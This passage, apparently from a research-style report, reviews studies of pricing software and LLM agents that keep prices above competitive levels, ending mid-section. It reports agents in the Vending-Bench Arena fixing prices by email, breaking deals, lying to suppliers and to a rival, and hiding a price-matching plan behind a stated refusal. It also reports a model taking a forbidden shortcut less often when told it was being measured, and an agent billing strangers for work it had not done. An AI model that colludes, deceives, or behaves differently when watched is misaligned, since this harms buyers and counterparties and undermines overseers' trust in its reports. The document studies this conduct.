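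Small changes to the updating step matter too. Prices became competitive when John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had their agents also update the cells for prices they hadn't charged, using the profit those prices would have earned.

### What happens with other algorithms

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so what an agent learns about a price of 1.70 also changes its estimates for 1.66 and 1.74. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found less collusion with these algorithms than with simpler Q-learning, although many studies had assumed there would be more. In the standard market, two Q-learning agents reached an index of about 0.6 after a million rounds. Two agents using DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, reached only 0.1 after 100,000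 rounds, and two using PPO, which adjusts the probability of choosing each price directly, stayed near 0. The gap was smaller in a market where buyers always chose the cheaper seller and each seller had limited capacity. There, the two deep-learning methods scored about 0.3 and Q-learning about 0.5.

Deng and colleagues also sent deep-learning agents into a market with a trained Q-learning agent that could no longer update its table. The Q-learning agent kept charging about 1.8, while the newcomers settled near 1.6 and took most of the profit. A real firm in the incumbent's position would presumably retrain its software. Even the newcomers' price was well above the competitive price of 1.47.

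Bichler and colleagues proved that algorithms end up at or very near the competitive price if they rarely pick a price that would have earned clearly less than another price, on average, over all past rounds. The bandit algorithms in *The Illusion of Collusion* get this comparison wrong.

In experiments with other simple algorithms, including a faster version of Exp3, Bichler and colleagues found sustained high prices only when every seller used the same upper confidence bound algorithm, or when they used Q-learning. Mixing different algorithms brought prices close to the competitive level. Of the algorithms tested, only Q-learning keeps a record of rivals' prices, so the others could not have learned to punish a price cut. The results are reassuring about firms whose software keeps no such record, but they don't cover software that tracks competitors.

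Differences between agents aren't a dependable protection either. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) found in *Beyond Human Intervention* that it is hard for both firms to reach high profits when their agents have different settings. But the high profits came back with a slightly more complex agent that learned both to predict its rival's behaviour and to profit from it.

The strongest reply to the critics so far is by Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning agents in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their partners and how easily a clever opponent could exploit them. Each firm then chose which type of agent to use and how fast it should keep learning. The agents played 10,000 rounds against opponents they hadn't trained with, which is about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. The researchers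 looked for equilibria, where neither firm would want to change its choice alone.

When both firms had a cost of 1, one equilibrium gave an index of about 0.7 and another about 0.5, so collusion could survive both a short time limit and a free choice of strategy. When one firm's cost was 0.8, that firm did best with agents that priced competitively, and collusion didn't last. The original simulations had found an index of 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but the firms in them couldn't choose their strategies. Luo and colleagues still gave their agents a large advantage by training them in a market with the same demand and costs as the one they later competed in.

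### From simulated markets to real ones

In a simulation, researchers know the competitive price exactly, and they can force a price cut and observe the response 1,000 times. This lets them establish that software can learn to keep prices high without instructions or communication, and examine how it does so. But the share of simulated runs that end in collusion is not an estimate of the risk in any real market. In the same two-firm market, the index ranges from about 0 to 0.9 depending on the algorithm, and there is little evidence that many firms use the algorithm that scores highest.

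In real markets, firms also cut prices for innocent reasons, such as finding a cheaper supplier. A rival's agent that retaliates against such a cut starts a pointless price war, and one that doesn't may invite more undercutting. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that lasting cost changes visible to only one firm, which they didn't model, might make collusion harder to sustain. They also suggest that an authority suspicious of particular firms could obtain their pricing algorithms and test them in a close replica of their market, which wouldn't require knowing how common collusion is.

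## Experiments with language models that set prices

When economists put LLM agents into the simulated market used to study Q-learning agents, prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Later experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the mix of sellers, and that most of the high prices aren't sustained by a threat of retaliation against sellers who cut prices.

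### Two prompts, 300 rounds

Fish and colleagues ran the first of these experiments with GPT-4, which they chose because it did best at finding the most profitable price for a seller with no rivals. Two GPT-4 agents, one for each firm, competed in the standard market for 300 rounds. They couldn't communicate, and nothing in their prompts indicated that the rival was also software. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two prompts in December 2023 and January 2024.

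Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ only in what follows:

- The profit prompt adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting prompt suggests trying "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data. It points out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and asks the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that nothing else earns more.

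Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. With the undercutting prompt, the price over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Each firm's profit averaged 28.6, which gives a collusion index of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

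The undercutting prompt adds no information the model lacked. When the researchers asked agents with the profit prompt whether pricing below the competitor usually means selling more, they consistently answered yes. The wording changed prices by changing the emphasis, which makes it harder for a firm or regulator to judge a prompt by reading it.

When one firm used the profit prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival. A firm in that position may therefore have a reason to drop the profit prompt. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

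In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which is several generations newer than GPT-4, in 21 runs with the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives a profit index of about 0.43. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, between firms or from round to round. The medians, 1.72 for price and 29.2 for profit, are probably a better guide to a typical run.

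Neves and Bussmann, who work for Brazil's competition authority, found some support for this result in a different market with different models. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, they tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in a two-firm market where the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Their agents also settled above the competitive price without being told to, and the results differed between English and Portuguese prompts.

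### What the agents wrote about price wars

The GPT-4 agents wrote plans before setting their prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. About 60% of those 239 sentences came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's written reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound each of the 42 runs to an early round, between the 2nd and the 13th, and replaced one agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars. They also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, in case those contradicted the new plan. They then had the model set a price and compared it with the price in the original run. They did this 3,024 times.

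The implanted sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because the profit prompt already made the agents cautious about cutting prices. Implanting a plan to undercut the rival lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both tests, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

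This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but the effect is small. One sentence about price wars moved the price by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, which is about 0.45. The test also covers only the first few rounds, before prices settle.

The prices provided a second piece of evidence. When one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other's price in the next round was on average about 1 cent lower with the profit prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues interpreted this as a mild scheme of rewards and punishments that was stronger where prices were higher. That interpretation has since come into doubt, because firms with no interest in punishing anyone also tend to follow each other's prices.

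Asking the model directly doesn't help either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, the answer was no. An honest seller could get that assurance and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

### Differences between sellers

It is unusual for competitors to be two copies of the same model with the same prompt. Keppo and colleagues' theory predicted that differences in patience and data would weaken collusion. They tested this with a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

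Each agent's prompt included a discount factor to set its patience. The factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-term agents, which were meant to consider only the current round. The table's competitive prices for three and five sellers come from the standard market's formula.

| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Price above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
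| Two short-term agents | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-term | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
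| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

For the larger markets, Keppo and colleagues report much smaller gaps of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. When each market is compared with the competitive price for its own number of sellers, four sellers charge about as much above that price as two do, and five sellers still charge 15% above it. Even 15% may be too low, because the five sellers' prices never settled and the reported price is the lowest of the five in the last round. More competitors do seem to bring prices closer to the competitive level eventually, but by less than reported.

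With three sellers, the agents' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price, so they may have found the most profitable price for the group. But 2.00 is also a round number and twice the cost given in the prompt, so they may have chosen it for one of those reasons instead.

Impatience had the effect that theory predicts, at least when the prompt stated it as a number. Fish and colleagues had stated it more vaguely, changing the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often, possibly because the new sentence drew attention to the future. But the instruction was weak, because a firm can prefer earlier profit and still have patience far above the threshold of 0.39.

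When agents have unequal data, prices can stay above the competitive level of 1.47 even with little prospect of punishment for undercutting. In a typical run, the agent without data on its rival's prices cautiously kept its own at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response, and then took advantage of the fixed price by moving to 1.55, which is close to the most profitable response to 1.60. Buyers paid about 7% more than under competition, although neither firm seems to have been deterring the other from cutting its price.

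Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the number of rounds before prices settled from 195 to 458 but barely lowered the price. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price near 1.82 while the smaller one tried different prices, until the smaller model's price stayed between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then moved to 1.75 and took more of the sales.

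These percentages come from one model. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per combination. Differences in patience and data again lowered prices, but from a much higher level. Two patient agents charged 2.31, a mix of patient and short-term agents averaged 2.00, and agents with unequal data averaged 2.09, all above the monopoly price.

At a price of 2.31, each firm earns about 23.9 per round, only slightly more than the 22.3 it would earn under competition, because so many buyers leave the market. Two short-term GPT-5-mini agents instead charged 1.05, just above cost, and earned only about a tenth of the competitive profit. An agent that sets prices both too high and too low isn't pricing well, and its high prices are hard to describe as a successful cartel.

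### Markets with models from different companies

In real markets, competing shops may buy pricing tools that run on models from different developers. Lee (2026) tested such mixtures in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a market with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were the cheapest from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with their reasoning set as low as possible. Lee tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and used a shortened version of the profit prompt.

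The table gives results for eight of them over the last 50 rounds. The buyers' score measures consumer surplus on a scale where 1 is the competitive price and 0 is the monopoly price. A negative score means buyers do worse than under a monopoly.

| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Buyers' score | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
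| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

In the GPT market, most runs drifted to high prices, between 2.80 and 3.20, and profits were low because customers had left. The market therefore scored below zero on the collusion index, which could be mistaken for fierce competition. The agents' plans contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay close to the other firms' prices, so the whole market followed whichever firm had moved last.

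Much of the remaining variation depends on each model's opening price and when it stopped changing its price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude agent at 2.50, the midpoint of the permitted range of 0 to 5. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, prices stayed at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

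Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The collusion index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini agents and two Claude or DeepSeek agents scored higher than the average of the two models' single-model markets, probably because Gemini's prices started and ended high. Markets with Claude but no Gemini scored lower. These patterns are suggestive at best, because after a correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one of each model clearly differed from the single-model average, and only on one of two statistical tests.

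The effect on stability is much clearer. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

The model that kept prices high earned less than the models that followed it. When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini firms charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. This 6-cent difference shifted profit from each Gemini firm to each DeepSeek firm, in an amount equal to about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The theory of collusion predicts that the Gemini firms would punish this undercutting by lowering their own prices. But after round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

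Prices therefore stayed high in these markets with little retaliation. The models were small and did almost no reasoning, so they may not be typical, and Lee expects their ranking to go out of date quickly. The lack of retaliation is harder to dismiss, because it raises the same doubt about the original GPT-4 result.

### Forcing one agent to cut its price

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) adapted the forced price cut, which Calvano and colleagues had used on Q-learning agents, to language models.

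The researchers pause a running market and copy it, including the price history, the agents' notes and the random numbers that will shape the models' next answers. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one round, usually by 10%. They then let both versions continue and compare the rival's prices. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If the rival moves to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full.

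Even a firm that considers only this round's profit will match part of a competitor's price cut, roughly 3 to 4 cents of every 10. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the original cut is unprofitable. They checked this test on agents known to punish. Q-learning agents responded to a 10-cent cut by lowering their own price 13 cents, and an LLM agent with written instructions to retaliate lowered its price 17 cents.

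Of nine models that set prices from a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. Six of the other eight ran on Tran and Yu's own prompt, with average prices from 1.59 to 2.39. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, charged about 2.31 and lowered its price by only 1.5 cents in response to a 10-cent cut. Over seven rounds, a firm that undercut it by the most profitable amount gained the equivalent of almost four rounds of competitive profit. The other agent, which was the same model, didn't undercut it.

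Tran and Yu tested where such prices came from by multiplying every amount in the market by ten, as if the firms had switched to a currency worth a tenth as much. This doesn't change the competition, so the firms should also charge ten times as much, but most models didn't. Mistral-7B charged 1.81 in the original currency and the equivalent of 1.51 in the new one. Qwen3-32B's price fell from 1.91 to 1.59, and Phi-4's from 1.86 to 1.43, which is below the competitive price. These models were anchoring on familiar-looking numbers. In a simulated stock market from the same study, the cartel-like results came from fixed rules, such as placing orders of about the same size however much others traded.

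The remaining models ran in a close copy of the setup by Fish and colleagues, with the profit prompt:

| Agent | Average price | Response to each 10 cents of a cut | Response of a firm that maximises current profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | 10.1 cents | 3.7 cents |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt to maximise only current profit | 1.48 | 4.5 cents | 4.0 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.54 | 4.2 cents | 4.0 cents |
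| gpt-oss-20b | 1.53 | 2.3 cents | 4.1 cents |

OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models priced only slightly above the competitive level. The strongest evidence against inferring punishment from price patterns comes from a version of gpt-oss-20b with instructions to ignore future profit. Its price followed the rival's previous price about twice as closely as GPT-4's had, although its instructions gave it no reason to punish a rival. The pattern that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4's prices is therefore not evidence of punishment.

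Tran and Yu ran eight 100-round sessions with GPT-5.2, and the results were mixed. Two sessions settled at cartel-like prices of 1.81 and 1.87 and earned almost the monopoly profit. One settled at 2.56, where each firm earned only 61% of the competitive profit. Two ended fairly close to the competitive price, and in another the two firms' prices were almost a dollar apart. In the last two, prices were still falling when the session ended. Profit averaged 1.14 times the competitive level, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

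That fits the earlier GPT-5.2 result better than it may seem. The 21 runs by Fish and colleagues had 300 rounds to settle, and profit averaged 1.22 times the competitive level.

In both cartel-like sessions, GPT-5.2 matched every forced cut in full. Some of its written plans include this rule, such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Tran and Yu then restarted one of these sessions with the same history and written plans, but changed the goal to current profit only. The model then lowered its price by only about 4 cents for every 10 cents of a forced cut, even though the plans still included the rule to match. So the model matched cuts in full only when future profit counted, as the theory of collusion would predict. This check covers one session and four forced cuts, so it strongly suggests this explanation but does not prove it.

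It is also unclear whether the matching made the cuts unprofitable. In the cartel-like sessions, the firm that cut its price lost an average of about a third of a round's competitive profit. But it lost nearly as much when the rival was only maximising current profit, because the firm that made the cut also changed its own later prices.

The test forces a price cut for one round, so it would miss an agent that punishes only large or lasting cuts. More importantly, Tran and Yu didn't test GPT-4, the model that produced the original result.

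### What remains of the first finding

No later study has overturned the finding that two GPT-4 agents with an ordinary business instruction charged well above the competitive price. The experiment with implanted plans also found that text about price wars can raise GPT-4's prices, though only slightly. But there is no evidence that a GPT-4 agent would have punished a rival for cutting its price. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any high prices that learning algorithms reach without human design, so their claim holds under that definition. If collusion requires punishment, the claim is unproven for GPT-4 and has decent support for GPT-5.2.

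The finding also doesn't hold for language models in general. In nearly the same setup, the gpt-oss models priced close to the competitive level, while GPT-5-mini in a similar experiment priced above the monopoly level. None of these pricing experiments used the most capable models of late 2026, so the trend is hard to judge. Better models may make fewer pricing mistakes and be better at deliberately keeping prices high, but GPT-5.2 is the only case so far that suggests this.

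Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers in the same way whatever process inside the model produced them. An experiment by Tran and Yu seems to confirm this. They trained small models to set prices against two kinds of scripted rival. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep their own price high, while models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Although they had learned different strategies, both kinds of pair charged 2.00 in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

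In the pairs that had learned only to keep prices high, the rival didn't react when one agent cut its price, and a 10% cut gained that agent 39% of a round's competitive profit. In the best-studied pair that had learned to match the rival's price, the same cut lost 18%. This deterrent held in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% still increased profit.

The cause of a high price matters to buyers mainly because it affects how long the price lasts. If no firm punishes price cuts, a competitor with better software, or a person who notices the opportunity, can undercut the others and keep the gain. That should eventually bring prices down, but it may take a while. In Lee's markets, the cheaper firms undercut by only a few cents, the others mostly let them, and prices stayed high to the end.

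A firm has a reason to fix or replace an agent that charges 2.31 and earns barely more than the competitive profit. It has no such reason if the agent earns nearly the monopoly profit, whether or not any threat is involved. None of these experiments let firms replace their agents, so the results may exaggerate how long the worst mistakes would last in a real market.

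## Trials in which AI agents run a shop

In the pricing experiments, a language model only set a price each round. In other trials, the model ran a whole shop, so it also chose products, ordered stock and answered messages. In simulations where the agents could email their competitors, several models agreed with rivals to keep prices high. In real shops, where customers could message the agent, the usual failure was selling goods below cost or giving them away.

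### How the simulated competition works

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, built the best-known simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Demand depends on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The prompt tells the model that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

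Vending-Bench Arena puts several AI-run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own money. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), each agent in the July 2026 round had a human alias and knew that its rivals were AI models, but not which ones. The agents could also send reports to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act on them, but never did.

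Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A price cut of one cent can therefore take nearly all of a competitor's sales. Competition is weaker in the standard test market, where some buyers stay with the more expensive product.

### Price agreements in 2026

| Model | Results reported | Price agreements in the Arena |
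|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel with all three rivals |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| GPT-5.5 | June | Never accepted an invitation |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in its five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
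| Kimi K3 | July | Accepted the floor |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time |
| GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | September | None |

Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors by email, according to Claude World. Inc. reports that it told one of them it was already coordinating with another, GPT-5.2. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!"

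In one run, Opus 4.8 accepted a price-fixing deal and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It had first considered whether another agent might report it, and concluded that coordinating prices was "a business strategy". Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking that it had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than those models, partly because it fell for scams and overpaid suppliers.

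Fable 5 went back to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers both the Arena games and a separate business simulation, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. This explains only part of the gap, because the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

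These price agreements are fragile. In the July round, all three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

Each bottle sold at $2.15 brings a profit of 65 cents. If three sellers share the customers equally, each makes about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. A seller that charges $2.14 and takes all the customers makes 64 cents, nearly three times as much. In the standard test market, the best one-round price cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only about a fifth. The Arena's last day is also known in advance. Nobody can retaliate after it, and in theory this weakens the threat of a price war on earlier days too.

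According to Сизов, Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight, and it complained to Sol but not to management. Once Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. TechFeed counts 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

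Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some press reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), say that Opus 5 finished first with $11,182, but that figure was its average in the solo version.

In September, none of the three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) colluded, though all three lied to suppliers. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The average across the three was about $8,900, compared with about $5,900 per seller in July, when sellers repeatedly formed and broke cartels. Different models played in the two rounds, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion lost money, but it does show that sellers could score well without colluding. Fable 5, which started all the cartels in its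 games, finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The final balance is also a poor measure of what customers paid, because an agent can earn more by buying its stock cheaply. Andon Labs says the top models tend to share two traits, one of which is buying at good prices.

Within eight months, successive Claude models organised cartels, joined fewer of them, started them again and finally refused them. A change in training is one likely reason. According to *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026), Anthropic removed training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents before it released Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs believes this training had contributed to the dishonest dealing. A shop that upgrades its model could therefore get a pricing agent that treats competitors quite differently, even if the prompt stays the same.

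### How an open agreement differs from tacit collusion

Sellers that can email each other can propose a common price directly instead of inferring one from each other's behaviour. They can also say how they would punish a price cut. In one game, Opus 4.8 urged a seller to restore its agreed prices and warned that in a price war "Eastport would bleed out first". Researchers who forced agents to cut prices could only infer such threats from what rivals charged next.

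But a promise doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Sol's price floor lasted only until the others accepted it. An open agreement may therefore have little effect on prices, but in most countries a price-fixing deal between competitors is illegal even if it fails, whereas high prices without any agreement are usually legal. Having software make the deal is no obvious defence.

Open agreements are easier to detect because they leave messages that a firm or an authority can read. Reading them helps only if the model states its intentions there. NeuronFeed describes a case where Fable 5 turned down a cartel, writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while it privately planned to match its competitors' prices. Someone reading only the emails would see a refusal. The plan doesn't prove collusion, since honest competitors also match prices.

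### Whether the agents were just playing a game

The Arena rewards only money, and many of the agents knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated cartels like bluffing in a board game. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Yet in one run it also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 competed in the same games as Fable 5, never accepted a price agreement and earned more.

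A model could also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Fable 5.2, released in November, came 12th in the solo version. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled the research paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible parts of the test, and its cautious orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

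*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different kind of test, in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

Opus 5.5 may therefore have refused to collude only because it suspected a test. Figures from Anthropic's own audits make that less likely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. That small difference can hardly explain why Opus 5.5 never colluded and Opus 5 did in every game. However, the audits covered other tasks, and the percentages don't show whether awareness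 made the models behave better or worse.

The small number of games is a more basic problem. Andon Labs ran five Arena games for the June results and four for the September ones, and the outcome of each game depends on which models are in it. Even solo scores vary a lot. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested models on the original version of the benchmark, found that every model had some runs that went completely off track.

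Andon Labs designs and runs the simulated Arena games and chooses which of the agents' messages to publish. It has done paid work for Anthropic, but its most damaging results are about Anthropic's models, so favouritism is a less obvious concern than the fact that no other group has repeated the games. So far, the games show that several leading models would fix prices when they could communicate with their rivals and had a goal of making money, but the results can't be used to estimate how often agents would do so in real shops.

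### Real shops and persuasive customers

Agents in the Arena can negotiate with each other but not with customers. In an office shop, the agent has no rival agents to email, but customers can message it all day.

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened the first of these shops in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. Claude's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Employees talked Claude into issuing discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only noted the request. The shop's net worth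 fell from about $1,000 to roughly $800.

One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added several controls. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research the price and delivery time before giving a quote. Quotes became higher and more realistic. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had moved there from discounts and giveaways. The Indie Feed's *The Real-World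 AI Frontier* (2026) recounts how customers also got a human voted in as the shop's chief executive.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal put more pressure on the agent that ran their newsroom machine. The machine began with $1,000, and the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The staff persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. A later version added an AI chief executive, but a reporter produced fake board documents suspending the chief executive's powers, and everything was free again. Reporters looking for a story are not typical customers, but in a public shop with the same agent, a few people like them could make everything free for every customer.

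Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where AI agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. The machines had taken in more than $14,000, before costs, from over 500 users.

Andon Labs has since moved its trials to premises open to the public. At Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in 2026, an agent named Luna has a budget and a corporate card and chooses the products and prices, while people do the physical work, according to Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026). At a Stockholm café, an agent named Mona brought in 44,000 kronor in sales but lost money on one event, according to Distill Intelligence.

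More capable models haven't made real businesses profitable so far, but the recent losses have little to do with pricing. In December 2026, Andon Labs published a trial in which three leading models started 15 online businesses with $1,000 each. All 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing $89 on average, but made no sales. In a separate trial by Bottleneck Labs, seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours, and one billed strangers for work it hadn't done (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Three days is very little time to build a business, and agents without customers had no opportunity to overcharge.

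The office shops are more useful for judging price limits. If ordinary software had refused any price below cost, the first shop could not have sold its metal cubes at a loss, however persuasive the customers were. That price floor would not have stopped the refunds and store credits of the second phase, because those don't change the posted price.

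## Market data on firms that adopted pricing software

Economists have also looked for the effects of pricing software in the prices charged by real fuel stations, online sellers and landlords. These studies don't depend on an invented market, but researchers often don't know which firms use the software and can't observe what those firms would have charged without it. The studies have found both higher and lower prices, sometimes in the same market at different times.

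Profit margins could rise after firms adopt pricing software for at least three reasons. The firms may be colluding. The software may estimate demand better than managers did, which would raise profits even for a firm with no rivals. Or, as in Brown and MacKay's model, fast automatic reactions may reduce what rivals gain from cutting prices, even though no firm is punishing another. The table is a rough guide to what each explanation predicts.

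| Situation | Collusion | Better reading of demand | Fast reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with no local rival adopts | No change | Margin rises | No change |
| One of two rivals adopts | Little change | Adopter's margin rises | Both margins rise |
| Both rivals adopt | Margins rise | Margins rise | Margins rise if both commit to automatic rules |
| Demand falls | Adopters charge more than other firms | Adopters charge less than other firms | No clear prediction |

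### German fuel stations

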